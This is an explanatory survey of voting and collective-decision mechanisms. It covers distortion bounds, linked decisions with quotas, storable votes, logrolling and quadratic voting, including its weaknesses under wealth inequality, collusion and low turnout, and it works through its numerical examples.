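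The answer depends on how one compares people's utilities. A common convention scales each person's utilities to add up to 1. Under this convention, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that the distortion of the best ranking-based rule for *m* options grows in proportion to *m*² if the rule doesn't use chance, and to √*m* if it does.

A plurality vote among ten options shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that each option is the favourite of about 100 of 1,000 voters, and option A wins. A's supporters are almost indifferent and value every option at about 0.1, while everyone else values A at 0. Option B's supporters value only B, at 1, and the supporters of the other eight options value their favourite and B at 0.5 each. A's total utility is then about 10, while B's is about 510, or 51 times as much.

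Strategy-proofness limits the guarantee further. In *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, Lee (2013) sets each person's best option at 1 and their worst at 0, and describes a strategy-proof rule that guarantees a share of the best total proportional to *m*^(−2/3). The rule picks a voter at random and, with equal probability, chooses either her favourite or a random option from roughly her top *m*^(1/3). Earlier work by Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Peter Bro Miltersen implies that no strategy-proof rule based on rankings can guarantee a share of a larger order.

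The proof relies on Gibbard's 1977 result that any such rule is a lottery over rules that either consult one voter or choose between only two options. In an example with about 1,000 options, 1,000 voters each care only about a different favourite. Another 100 voters each like a different set of ten options and, almost as much, one common option that they rank eleventh. The common option has a total utility of about 100, while no other has much more than 2. But consulting a random voter selects it less than 1 per cent of the time, and comparing two random options selects it even less often.

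The guarantees are much better if preferences come from distances. In the metric model, voters and candidates are points in some space, and each voter wants the winner to be as close as possible. Suppose two candidates, A and B, are 1 apart and the vote is evenly split. B's supporters might all be at B, while A's supporters are almost exactly halfway between the two. The average distance is then 0.75 if A wins and 0.25 if B wins, so a rule that elects A has a distortion of 3. Reversing the names gives the same distortion for a rule that elects B. Tossing a coin gives an average distance of 0.5, for a distortion of 2.

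*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) credits Gkatzelis and colleagues with finding, in 2020, a rule without chance that achieves a distortion of 3 for any number of candidates, which is the best possible. The best possible figure for rules that use chance is still unknown, but it can't be lower than 2.1126. The best guarantee was 2.753 in 2024. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) lowered it to 2.1441, and *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports a further improvement to 2.1248.

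These bounds generally assume that voters report their rankings honestly. But choosing a random voter's favourite is strategy-proof and has a distortion of 3 − 2/*n* with *n* voters. In the metric model, requiring strategy-proofness therefore raises the worst-case ratio only from about 2.1 to 3.

A rule's worst-case ratio can be a misleading guide to how well it usually works. The Borda count has unbounded distortion when each voter's utilities add up to 1, because it can elect an option that everyone ranks second and nobody values at all. But *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites experiments in which the Borda count typically produced much higher total utility than other voting rules when preferences were based on distances.

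## Can deciding many issues together reveal which ones people care about?

Several separate yes-or-no decisions let voters show how strongly they feel, much as a third option does, because they can give up influence over one decision in return for more influence over another.

### Two voters and two reforms

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in 2007) begins with two voters and one reform. Each voter's value for the reform is drawn independently from −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally likely. If they vote and toss a coin when they disagree, their expected total is 0.75, all of it from the quarter of cases in which both are in favour. The first-best total is 0.875, which requires a voter with 2 at stake to prevail over an opponent with 1 at stake. This is impossible with a single reform, since everyone would claim to have 2 at stake.

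Now suppose there are two reforms, and each voter's values for them are independent. In a longer version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) let each voter emphasise exactly one reform. If the voters disagree about a reform and only one of them emphasised it, that voter's preference prevails. If they disagree and both or neither emphasised it, they toss a coin.

A voter gets her way with probability 7/8 on the reform she emphasises and 5/8 on the other. With separate votes, the probability would be 3/4 on each. Emphasising a reform therefore raises her chance of getting her way on it by 1/8 and lowers her chance on the other by the same amount, so she does best to emphasise the reform she cares about more. If she cares equally about both, she can choose at random.

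The expected total rises to 0.8125 per reform, which recovers half of what separate votes lose. The remaining loss comes from voters who care equally about both reforms, because their emphasis carries no information.

The improvement does not depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. If one voter values the reforms at 2 and 1 and the other values them at −1 and −2, each separate vote is a tie, settled by a coin toss. The first reform may then fail and the second pass, although both voters would prefer the reverse.

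With more reforms, each voter emphasises exactly half of them. The table shows how the loss shrinks if voters are as honest as this limit allows.

| Reforms decided together | Average share on which a voter must misstate her intensity | Expected total per reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary vote) | – | 0.750 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.813 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.828 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.844 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.865 |
| First-best | 0% | 0.875 |

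The first few reforms bring most of the gain. Going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.021.

### Quotas for reports

Jackson and Sonnenschein's general mechanism works for any number of people and options, and for any target rule that is ex ante efficient. The group faces *K* independent copies of the same problem. Each person must report each type in proportion to its prior probability, so with 100 reforms she reports each of the four values 25 times. The mechanism then applies the target rule to each problem as if the reports were true.

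A person can still lie by swapping her reports, for example 1 where her value is 2 and 2 where it is 1. Since types are independent and she makes each report just as often as before, the others' expected utility doesn't change. If she gained from the swap, the designer could build it into the target rule and make her better off and nobody worse off. This is impossible because the target rule is ex ante efficient.

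In the example, a supporter with values of 2 and 1 expects 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 if she reports them honestly and 2.125 if she swaps them. If the target rule instead favoured whoever cared less, she would gain by swapping despite the quotas.

When *K* is large, people's actual types nearly match their quotas, so they have to lie on only a small share of the problems, roughly proportional to 1/√*K*. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that everyone's average utility approaches the target level in every equilibrium. Anyone can secure nearly that much by reporting as honestly as the quotas allow, whatever the others do. Because the target is efficient, nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less.

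This result is stronger than those for most of the mechanisms considered so far, which may have bad equilibria alongside the good one. With three or more people, the mechanism needs an extra safeguard because some of them could coordinate their reports. It checks whether the reports look independent and replaces suspicious ones with random reports. The most that any coalition can gain then also shrinks towards zero.

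The original paper wrongly claimed that there is always an equilibrium in which people tell as few lies as their quotas allow. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with one person, three problems and three types, A, B and C, whose favourite options are *a*, *b* and *c*. The person must report each type once, but her true types are A, A and B. She could meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C and B.

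But suppose type A values *b* at 9 and *c* at 0, while type B values *b* at 10 and *c* at 8. The single lie gives her 0 + 10 = 10 on the last two problems. Reporting A, B and C takes two lies but gives her 9 + 8 = 17. Ball and colleagues show that one lie can lead to a chain of others, but that the total number of lies is at most the minimum number multiplied by one less than the number of types. The share of lies still falls to zero, so the main conclusion still holds.

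### Bargaining over many objects

Quotas also help when a buyer and a seller bargain. In Myerson's example, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. If the price is halfway between their reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 gains by claiming $80. When they bargain over many such objects, a quota requires the seller to claim $80 on exactly half of them and the buyer to claim $20 on exactly half.

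The seller can raise his expected gain on an object worth 0 to him from 30 to 45 dollars by reporting a value of 80. But he must then report 0 for an object worth 80 to him, which turns an expected gain of 5 dollars into an expected loss of 50. Together, the two false reports reduce his expected gain by 40 dollars. With many objects, the traders come close to the first-best gain of 35 dollars per object.

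Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still holds for each object alone. The quotas avoid it because the participation constraint now applies to the whole package, and almost nobody is strong on nearly every object. A seller who is strong on nearly all of them would have to sell some for less than they are worth to the seller, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let either side cancel the entire package after seeing the result, which seldom happens when there are many objects. Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* lets the traders send more refined reports, which makes the loss shrink exponentially with the number of objects and eliminates unwanted trades in the limit.

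### What the quotas assume

A designer who sets quotas has to know how often each type occurs. If the quota is half, a voter who cares a lot about only 30 per cent of the reforms must exaggerate on another 20 per cent, however many reforms there are. A voter who cares a lot about 80 per cent can say so for only half. Quotas reveal which issues matter most to a person, but not whether the issues as a whole matter more to her than to others.

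Independence matters too. Emphasising a reform helps a voter only if the other voter disagrees with her about it, in which case it raises her chance of winning by 1/2. Suppose she has 2 at stake on a reform where the probability of disagreement is 10 per cent, and 1 at stake on another where it is 50 per cent. Emphasis is worth 2 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.1 on the first reform and 1 × 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 on the second, so she emphasises the second even though she cares more about the first.

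The theorem also assumes that the problems are alike, but few groups face a hundred decisions of similar importance. If a council has to decide on one new hospital and ninety-nine parking rules, getting their way on parking would do little to compensate the people who lose on the hospital.

Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, studied whether a designer could do without the distribution by requiring strategy-proofness when there are finitely many yes-or-no issues. A strategy-proof rule can respond only to how a person's values compare across issues, so it treats someone with values of 4 and 3 the same as someone with values of 8 and 6. Any such rule is equivalent to giving each person one divisible point to spread over the issues.

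One of Hortala-Vallve's rules scales each person's values so that their squares add up to 1. For example, values of 4 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.6. With *n* people, the rule adopts each proposal with probability 1/2 plus the sum of everyone's scaled values for it divided by 2*n*. Each person does best by reporting her values honestly. For example, an honest report from a person with values of 4 and 3 raises her expected payoff by (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6)/(2*n*) = 5/(2*n*), compared with 4/(2*n*) if she claims to care only about the first proposal.

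This rule sometimes rejects proposals that everybody wants. If one person has values of 4 and 3 and another has 3 and 4, each proposal passes with only 85 per cent probability. Hortala-Vallve proves that no strategy-proof rule can both respond to intensity and always follow a unanimous vote. Quotas avoid this problem only by relaxing strategy-proofness so that honesty need only be best on average, and even then they can force people to misreport which side they are on.

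### When decisions arrive one at a time

People often learn how much they care about a decision only when it comes up. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that their quotas still work over time if there are enough decisions and people are patient enough. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, work out the best rule when people are less patient.

One of their examples is a hospital patient who can ring for a nurse. The patient always enjoys a visit, but a visit is worth the nurse's time only if the need is serious. The hospital can't charge for visits or check afterwards how serious the need was, so it can encourage honesty only through promises about future visits.

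Under the best rule, the patient has a budget of visits that the hospital grants on request. Each visit uses up one unit, and the hospital also adjusts the budget up or down when the patient does not ring. At first, the nurse comes exactly when the need is serious. After a random length of time, the patient either gets a visit in every period from then on or never gets one again. Efficiency falls over time because the hospital eventually runs out of promises that can still influence the patient. Efficiency is also lower when needs are more persistent, meaning that a serious need today makes one tomorrow more likely.

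### Votes that can be saved

A quota for every type would be hard to explain to a committee. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed a simpler rule with the Governing Council of the European Central Bank in mind. Members receive one vote per meeting and may save it for a later meeting.

Suppose two members meet twice, and their values for each proposal are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At the second meeting, they use all their remaining votes. The table shows the probability that a member gets her way at each meeting, depending on what both members do at the first.

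| First meeting | Wins first meeting | Wins second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| She votes, the other saves | 1 | 1/2 |
| She saves, the other votes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both save | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Whatever the other member does, voting now raises her chance of winning today by 1/4 and lowers her chance next time by 1/4. The average strength of feeling next time is 1/2, so she should vote now if her value is above 1/2 or below −1/2.

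Each member then expects 9/32 from the two meetings, compared with 8/32 from ordinary votes and 10.7/32 from the first-best. The whole gain comes from the first meeting. A member who has saved a vote casts both votes at the second meeting even if she hardly cares about the proposal, so on average that meeting produces no more than an ordinary vote would.

Casella proves that storable votes always help a group of two, however many meetings it holds. In larger groups, the harm from votes saved for the last meeting can outweigh the gain. If one of three members has saved a vote, she can force a coin toss against the other two at that meeting even when she is almost indifferent. With two meetings and uniform values, storable votes do worse than ordinary votes for groups of three and five but better for all other sizes. Casella's calculations suggest that more meetings, larger groups and less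 polarised preferences all help.

If members know all the issues in advance, they can also divide their votes among them at once. In *Qualitative voting*, Hortala-Vallve (2012) studies a rule of that name, which gives each voter a fixed number of votes to spread freely over a set of issues. With two voters, two issues and independent, uniformly distributed intensities, both voters expect to do better than under majority rule. Jackson and Sonnenschein's two-reform mechanism is a restricted version in which each voter has three votes and must cast at least one on each reform, so no one can put all three on the same reform.

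Casella and Gelman (2008) applied storable votes to referenda with large electorates. In a simple version, each voter gets an ordinary vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to use on any of them. Researchers have since compared this version with quadratic voting on California ballot propositions.

### Storable votes in the laboratory

With more than two members or meetings, the best moment to use a vote is hard to calculate. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested whether this difficulty matters, using 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one ordinary vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Each student's value for a proposal was a whole number between −100 and 100, which the student learned only when the proposal came up. Most sessions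 lasted 30 rounds, with new groups each round.

The table gives the theoretical predictions. A score of 0 means the group does no better than tossing a coin whenever its members disagree, and 100 means it achieves the first-best.

| Voters | Ordinary votes | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7, depending on the equilibrium | 80.7 |
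| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 |

The results closely matched these predictions. On average, storable votes scored 38 points more than ordinary votes with two voters and 4 points more with six, but 3 points less with three. Overall, the students secured 93 per cent of the available gain.

The students achieved this without playing the equilibrium strategies. Nearly all of them cast more votes when they cared more, but they differed in how much they had to care before adding votes. In equilibrium with two voters and two proposals, a student uses either both bonus votes or neither on the first proposal, but most students also used just one when the proposal's value to them was intermediate. Using just one may even have helped, because two voters who cooperated fully would do the same and score 44 instead of 37.

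The experiment is good evidence that people can use storable votes without solving a difficult game, but weaker evidence that committees should adopt them. The experimenters drew the values independently, as the theory assumes, and the gain is small for six voters. They also calculated the scores for ordinary votes from the students' values instead of having the students vote that way.

### Trading votes with other people

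Legislators already link decisions by trading votes, a practice known as logrolling. One legislator supports another's bill in return for support on their own. Casella and Macé (2020) point out that logrolling is well documented in the US Congress and among members of international organisations.

Whether a vote trade raises total utility depends on how it affects the people left out of it. Suppose three neighbours, Ann, Bob and Cat, vote on a playground and a flower bed. The playground is worth *x* to Ann and −2 to each of the others, while the flower bed is worth *x* to Bob and −2 to each of the others. Majority rule rejects both. If Ann and Bob agree to support each other's project, both pass. Ann and Bob each gain *x* − 2, and Cat loses 4.

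Ann and Bob will trade whenever *x* is more than 2, because nothing in the bargain makes them take account of Cat's loss. But the trade raises the total only when *x* is more than 4. At *x* = 5 it raises the total by 2, and at *x* = 3 it lowers the total by 2.

Trades can also be unstable. At *x* = 5, Cat can offer to support the playground if Ann votes against the flower bed. Ann then gets 5 instead of 3, and Cat loses 2 instead of 4. But Bob and Cat would now both prefer to vote the playground down, which brings everyone back to the start. Unless somebody enforces the agreements, the result may depend on who makes the last offer.

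Storable votes impose less on third parties than vote trades do. As Casella explains, a member who casts extra votes on one decision has fewer left for the others, which gives everyone else more influence over those. In a trade, two people can combine their votes without giving Cat anything. Casella and Macé's review of theory and experiments, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2021), finds that trading votes for votes or for money is typically inefficient, and that letting people shift their own votes between decisions gives more encouraging results.

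### Who chooses the issues?

Linking decisions gives more power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose a committee has two members, and a project would benefit the chair by 1 but harm the other member by 2. If they vote on the project alone, they tie and toss a coin. Now suppose the chair adds a second proposal, which he barely cares about but which would harm the other member by 3, and each member may give extra weight to their vote on one proposal. The other member uses the extra weight to block the second proposal, and the chair uses his to pass the project.

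The chair emphasises the project. If the other member does the same, both proposals go to a coin toss and she expects to lose 2.5. If she emphasises the second proposal instead, she defeats it, but the project passes for certain and she loses 2. She therefore emphasises the second proposal. Adding that proposal has raised the chair's chance of getting the project from 1/2 to 1 and lowered the two members' expected total payoff from −0.5 to −1.

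Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem rules out this tactic by assuming that every issue comes from the same known distribution. In practice, a group would need some protection against decoys, such as a rule that fixes the list of issues before members know their values.

Choosing the order of votes can give a committee's chair an advantage. Casella (2011) studied committees in which each member has one bonus vote. Costa (2010), in *Linking Decisions and Storable Votes*, summarises an earlier version in which a chair chooses the order. The order can signal where the chair plans to use his bonus vote, and other members may then use theirs on other issues. This reduces the competition the chair faces, but total utility may rise or fall.

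Redefining the issues can also help under ordinary majority rule. A council that sets budgets for parks and roads could vote on each budget separately, or first on the total and then on the difference between them. For voters who want the outcome to be as close as possible to their ideal point, Shi and colleagues found that voting on the total and then the difference is often better when preferences on the original issues follow the same distribution.

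## Does charging the square of the votes cast lead to the utilitarian choice?

With storable votes, each extra vote on a proposal uses up one vote that could go to another decision, no matter how many the voter has already cast on that proposal, so people tend to concentrate their votes on a single decision. Quadratic voting makes each extra vote more expensive. A person may buy any number of votes for or against a proposal, including fractions, and pays the square of that number. Half a vote costs 0.25, one vote costs 1 and three votes cost 9. The side with more votes wins, and each voter then receives an equal share of what the others paid.

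### Why the price is the square

Suppose that each vote has the same small chance *p* of changing the decision, whoever casts it. For a neighbour who values the playground at *v*, buying *x* votes for the side she prefers is worth *p* × |*v*| × *x* and costs *x*². Her net gain is largest at

*x* = *p* × |*v*|/2.

A neighbour who values the playground at +5 therefore buys two and a half times as many votes as one who values it at +2. The votes for the playground minus the votes against it equal *p*/2 times the total value, so the playground wins exactly when the total is positive. With values +5, −2 and −2 and *p* = 0.1, the supporter buys 0.25 votes and the two opponents buy 0.1 each, so the playground wins by 0.25 votes to 0.2.

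If *x* votes cost *x* to the power *a* instead, people buy votes in proportion to |*v*| to the power 1/(*a* − 1). The table shows the results for two cases. The neighbours should build in the first, where their values total +1, but not in the second, where they total −1.

| Cost of *x* votes | Votes are proportional to | Values +5, −2, −2 | Values +3, −2, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*^1.5 | *v*² | Build (25 against 8) | Build (9 against 8) |
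| *x*² | \|*v*\| | Build (5 against 4) | Don't build (3 against 4) |
| *x*³ | √\|*v*\| | Don't build (2.2 against 2.8) | Don't build (1.7 against 2.8) |

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that if voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will change the outcome, only a quadratic price leads to the utilitarian choice for every possible set of values. If the price is instead the number of votes raised to a power *a*, the person who cares most decides alone as *a* falls towards 1, while everyone buys about one vote as *a* grows, which gives majority rule.

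### From three neighbours to a million people

Three neighbours are too few for this argument, because one person's votes then move the total a lot. Suppose each neighbour's value is again equally likely to be +5, +2, −2 or −5, and everyone buys *k* votes per unit of value. The other two neighbours' votes then either cancel out or leave one side ahead by at least 3*k*. A neighbour at +2 who buys 2*k* votes can change the outcome only when the other two cancel out, and any fraction of a vote would be enough to do that. She would therefore buy fewer votes, and votes would no longer be proportional to values.

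A continuous range of values helps, but not enough. If values are uniform between −5 and 5 and everyone buys votes in proportion to their value, the last vote bought by a neighbour with a value of +5 is only half as likely to matter as her first.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proves that these differences fade enough for the welfare loss to tend to zero as the population grows. In the model, voters draw their values independently from a distribution that everyone knows, with fixed upper and lower limits and a positive density in between. The outcome changes gradually as the vote total passes zero, as it might if a narrow margin led to a recount. The loss weights each decision by what is at stake and runs from 0 for always choosing correctly to 100 per cent for always choosing wrongly, so a coin toss scores 50 per cent. The theorem covers every equilibrium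 in which people with the same value act alike.

The equilibria differ greatly depending on whether the average value is zero. If it is, everybody buys votes almost exactly in proportion to their value, and the number of votes per person shrinks with the fourth root of the population, *N*. In a population 10,000 times as large, each person buys a tenth as many. To derive the fourth root, let β be the number of votes people buy per unit of value. The vote total is then typically about β√*N* away from zero, so the chance that it is close enough to zero for one more vote to matter is about 1/(β√*N*). Since people buy votes in proportion to this chance, β² is proportional to 1/√*N*, and β is proportional to 1/*N*^(1/4).

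Now suppose that a million people have values spread evenly between −4 and +6. The average is +1, so the reform should pass. If its supporters were ahead by only a tenth of a vote, almost any opponent would pay 0.01 to defeat it. If they were ahead by ten votes, nobody would pay 100 to defeat it, so no vote would ever matter and the supporters would have no reason to buy any. In equilibrium they are ahead by about two votes, because overturning that lead costs 4, just what it is worth to someone at −4. (This assumes that the result changes quite sharply around a tie.)

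Nearly everyone buys a tiny fraction of a vote; a supporter at +5 buys about ten millionths. But a person whose value is extremely close to −4 buys about two votes and defeats the reform alone. The chance that such an extremist exists is about four in a million, and it is everyone else's only reason to buy votes. In general, this chance and the loss both shrink in proportion to 1/*N*.

Anyone who knew the distribution could pass the reform without a vote, but the organiser of a quadratic vote need not know it. For smaller groups there are only numerical results. Lalley and Weyl report calculations by Chandar and Weyl in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible welfare, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it.

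### When voters are unsure of the odds

Voters usually don't know the distribution of preferences. An opponent of a popular reform may take her own opposition as a sign that the reform is less popular than it seems. She then expects a closer result than its supporters do, so she buys more votes than a supporter who feels equally strongly. This helps the side that should lose on utilitarian grounds.

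Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, found that this effect caused a loss of at most 5 per cent in a range of examples. In one based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, quadratic voting lost 4 per cent and majority rule 47 per cent. But majority rule does better when values follow a bell curve around an uncertain average, losing nothing while quadratic voting loses up to 2.2 per cent.

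These results are less secure than the limit theorem because Weyl uses approximations instead of full proofs. Weyl is at least 90 per cent confident in the results labelled "claims" and about 75 per cent confident in those labelled "conjectures", one of which underlies the analysis of uncertain odds.

### More than two options

Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extended the theory to any number of options. Each person can buy votes for or against every option, and pays for each option in proportion to the square of the votes. The others share the money. If option *j* ends up with a net total of *V*ⱼ votes, it wins with probability

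e^*V*ⱼ / (e^*V*₁ + … + e^*V*ₘ).

With two options, one that leads by ten votes is almost certain to win, but each vote still changes the odds slightly. Eguia and colleagues prove that, if people's values are independent of each other's and no two options have the same average value, the probability of choosing the utilitarian option tends to 1 as the group grows. Each person's payment tends to zero. The people in the group know the distribution of values, but the designer doesn't need to, which partly answers Wilson's objection to mechanisms that depend on that distribution.

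The rule must let people vote against options as well as for them. If people could only vote in favour, and everyone expected a race between two options, nobody would spend money on a third, so it would have no chance of winning. Suppose 300 residents must choose between a playground, a flower bed and a bare lot. Each resident values them at 3, 2 and 0 or at 0, 2 and 3, with almost equal probability. The flower bed has the largest total value unless at least 200 residents are on one side, but it never wins a plurality vote in which everyone votes for their favourite. Under the quadratic rule it wins more than 96 per cent of the time. The two sides' votes on the playground and the bare lot largely cancel out. Both sides are willing to buy votes for the flower bed because they prefer it to an even chance of the playground or the bare lot.

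The result holds under some mistaken beliefs. If everybody wrongly believed that nearly all the residents were on the same side, the flower bed would still win more than 57 per cent of the time. Extremists also matter less than in the model with two options, where the winning side's lead stays at about two votes however many people take part. In this model, the number of votes grows without limit as the group grows, so nobody in a large enough group can afford to overturn the result alone. Eguia and colleagues do not claim efficiency for small groups, correlated values or groups whose members collude.

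### Earlier quadratic schemes

The quadratic price is older than quadratic voting. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed one in 1977 for choosing the amount of a public good when people know each other's preferences. In 1980 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave the first version of the argument that only a quadratic price makes people express their preferences in proportion to their strength. They also proposed a step-by-step procedure that they conjectured would work when preferences are private.

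The expected-externality mechanism leads to the same price. It pays each person what her report is expected to do for everyone else. If she raises her report slightly above *r*, she changes the decision only when the others' total value is very close to −*r*, and the others then lose *r*. Let *h* be the probability density of their total near zero, which in a large group hardly varies over the range of one person's reports. The others' expected benefit then falls at the rate *h* × *r*, so a report of *r* costs her

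*h* × *r*²/2

compared with a report of 0. Eguia and colleagues credit Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang with this result. The designer of an expected-externality mechanism must know *h*, whereas a voter who buys votes makes her own guess at how much they will matter.

Goeree and Zhang independently developed a bidding mechanism closely related to quadratic voting, designed for values that follow a bell curve centred on zero. They worked out an equilibrium for two people and tested the mechanism in the laboratory. Cárdenas, Mantilla and Zárate tested a version that used no cash. According to Lalley and Weyl, participants in these experiments did not follow the equilibrium exactly, but their votes were roughly proportional to their values, with some noise. The outcomes were much closer to the best possible than under majority rule.

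### Money or voice credits

The limit theorems for two options and for many options both assume that people pay for votes with money and that utility is quasilinear. Many proposals instead give everyone the same number of voice credits, an artificial currency that people can spend only on votes. A voter with 100 credits could buy ten votes on one issue, or five votes on each of four issues.

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, set out a simple model of this version. A voter has one credit, which she can divide as she likes, so the squares of her votes must add up to 1. If every vote has the same chance of mattering on every issue, her best number of votes on issue *k* is

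*x*ₖ = *v*ₖ / √(*v*₁² + … + *v*ₖ² + …),

where each *v* is how much she cares about that issue. With values of 4 and 3, she casts 0.8 votes on the first issue and 0.6 on the second, the same numbers as in Hortala-Vallve's strategy-proof rule. That rule decides by lottery, so each vote really does have the same effect on the odds. Under quadratic voting the side with more votes wins, and equal chances are only an approximation.

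Like quotas, credits reveal a person's priorities but not how much she has at stake overall. The decisions maximise total utility if people's overall stakes are similar, or if the group decides to count everyone's overall stake as equal.

Voters also have a reason to spend more votes on close issues, where a vote is more likely to change the outcome. People who care about close issues then have fewer votes left for other issues, so they have less influence on those than people who care about them equally but have no close issue to spend votes on.

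Casella and Sanchez note that there is no theory of equilibrium for quadratic voting over several issues. Lalley and Weyl avoid the problem by assuming that there are so many small issues that a credit saved for later has a fixed value to the voter. Credits then work like money, and the argument from equal chances applies again. But their limit theorem covers voters who pay with money, and neither it nor the theorem for many options applies to a fixed budget of credits.

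### Rich and poor voters

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl propose quadratic voting for democratic politics. They argue that existing protections for minorities with strong interests, such as supermajority rules and judicially protected rights, all work badly. The most obvious objection to quadratic voting is that the rich can afford more votes.

Suppose a town has four poor citizens for every rich one, and a unit of money is worth three times as much to a poor citizen as to a rich one. A reform would cost each rich citizen 1 unit of utility and give each poor citizen *u*, so it raises total utility if *u* is above 0.25. But a poor citizen buys votes as if she stood to gain only *u*/3, so under quadratic voting the reform passes only if *u* is above 0.75. Under majority rule it always passes. Quadratic voting makes the better choice when *u* is below 0.25, and majority rule does when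 *u* is between 0.25 and 0.75.

The bias disappears if rich and poor have the same range of opinions, because each group then leans the same way. The town could also remove the bias by charging poor citizens a third as much for their votes. But it would have to decide how much a unit of money is worth to each person, which is partly a moral judgment and would be open to political dispute.

Some critics object to selling votes even when it leads to the right decision. They argue that citizens have an equal claim to influence public decisions, as joint owners do over their property, and that wanting an outcome more does not entitle anyone to a larger say. Defenders reply that rich people already buy influence through lobbying and campaign donations, which quadratic voting might partly replace. Even if it did, a formal rule that gives richer citizens a larger say may be harder to justify than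 informal influence. Giving every citizen an equal budget of voice credits meets this objection, but the theorems that hold for money no longer apply.

Eguia and colleagues consider their result more relevant to groups such as the 300,000 member firms of the US Chamber of Commerce than to citizens of unequal wealth. They do not recommend the mechanism as the main way for a democracy to settle ideological questions.

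### Collusion and false identities

Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people can save money by spreading their purchases across several names. In the example with a million people, a lone opponent must pay 4 for the two votes that defeat the reform, but two opponents can buy one vote each for a total of 2. Any two people with values below −1 would gain from this, and 30 per cent of the population have such values. One person who registers under four names can buy half a vote under each for a total of 1.

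Weyl acknowledges that collusion could do great damage if nobody expected it. In calculations for an electorate the size of California's, with a few people who care enormously, a secret group of three to seven might be enough to do such damage. In that case, quadratic voting is hardly safer than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

The reply is that other people would not stay ignorant of the collusion for long. If they thought a group might try to overturn the result, they would expect their own votes to matter more and would buy more of them, making the result more expensive to overturn. In the California example, collusion by the 100 strongest opponents would then raise the loss from 0.058 per cent to only about 0.5 per cent. It would take roughly a thousand colluders to do serious harm, and a group that large would be hard to hide. When the two sides are evenly balanced, each colluder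 also has a reason to cheat the group by buying fewer votes than agreed.

Similarly, one or two dozen false identities could distort a statewide vote if nobody suspected fraud, but it would take hundreds of thousands if everyone expected it. These replies assume that the public can predict fairly accurately how much cheating will occur. Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, question this kind of assumption. They object that the case for efficiency assumes all voters have the same knowledge of their chance of being decisive, but does not allow for special interest groups sharing knowledge among their members.

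### Would anyone buy 0.005 of a vote?

Suppose a voter would gain 10,000 dollars if her side won, and each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (Kaplow and Kominers 2016) calculates that she should buy 0.005 votes for 0.0025 cents. Nobody would go to the polls for that. People who vote anyway, perhaps from a sense of duty, are unlikely to do this calculation, and many might just buy one vote for a dollar.

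A very small number of them could outvote everyone else. If 1 per cent of voters bought one vote each and the other 99 per cent bought 0.005 each, the 1 per cent would cast two-thirds of all the votes. The chance that a vote changes the outcome would then fall, so the careful buyers would buy even less. Kaplow and Kominers conclude that quadratic voting might end up quite close to one person, one vote.

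They also examine who votes. If people's reasons for voting are unrelated to their opinions, low turnout does no harm. If the two are related, the voters may be so unrepresentative that either side could win, whether the election uses quadratic voting or majority rule. Kaplow and Kominers (2020) study this kind of election further in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, using a model in which people decide whether to vote without considering their chance of deciding the result.

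At the other extreme, people might vote only when their chance of changing the result justifies the trouble. Suppose this trouble varies between people independently of their opinions and is almost zero for some. Under ordinary majority rule, turnout is then proportional to how much people care, so majority rule already leads to the utilitarian choice. Under quadratic voting, the gain from taking part is *p*²*v*²/4, so turnout grows with the square of a person's value. Those who turn out also buy votes in proportion to their value. A group's total votes therefore grow with the cube of its members' intensity, and 1,000 supporters at +3 would outvote 3,000 opponents at −2. Kaplow and Kominers consider this case interesting but unrealistic, because hardly anyone would vote in a large election.

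Weyl's answer to the problem of misjudged chances is that errors need not matter much if they are unrelated to people's values. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the factor by which people overestimate or underestimate their chance of mattering, as a share of its average. If the average value in the population is zero, the loss in a large group approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + *s*²)).

Quadratic voting loses 5 per cent when *s* = 0.5 and 15 per cent when *s* = 1. Majority rule loses about 10 per cent when values follow a bell curve, so quadratic voting remains better until *s* reaches about 0.76. If one side has a clear advantage, overestimating small chances can help, because people then buy more votes and make it more expensive for an extremist to win.

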